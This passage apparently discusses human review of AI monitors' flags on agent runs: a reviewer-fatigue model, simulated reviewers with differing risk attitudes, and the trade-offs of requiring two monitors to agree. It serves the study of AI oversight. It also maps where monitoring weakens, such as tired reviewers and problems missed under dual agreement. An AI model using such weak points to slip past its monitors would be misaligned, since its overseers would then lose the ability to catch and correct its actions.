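
In the model, sending more actions for review eventually makes the system less safe. Turan points out that this follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as they work. Nobody has fitted the fatigue formula to real people, who take breaks and make mistakes even when fresh. The idea is plausible, since a heavy workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect in alarm experiments, but the model's percentages shouldn't guide staffing.

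Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous: the cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. If human reviewers differ as much, a control room could calculate quite different PPVs for the same monitor depending on who decided which flags were correct.

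A second monitor could reduce the number of flags people have to review. Suppose that Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same error rates on agents' behaviour as on physics solutions, that 1% of 10,000 agent runs contained a real problem, and that each flag took five minutes to review. Fable alone would raise about 459 flags, 73 of them true, which would take 38 hours to review. If people reviewed only the runs that both monitors flagged, and the monitors' errors were independent, there would be about 125 flags, 56 of them true, which would take about ten hours.

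Requiring both monitors to agree would mean missing 17 more problems, and errors that the two monitors shared would add false flags. But each flag that reached the reviewer would have a 45% chance of being true instead of 16%. The reviewer should then believe the flags more readily, as long as they don't also count the monitors' agreement as new evidence, since every case they see was selected for that agreement.
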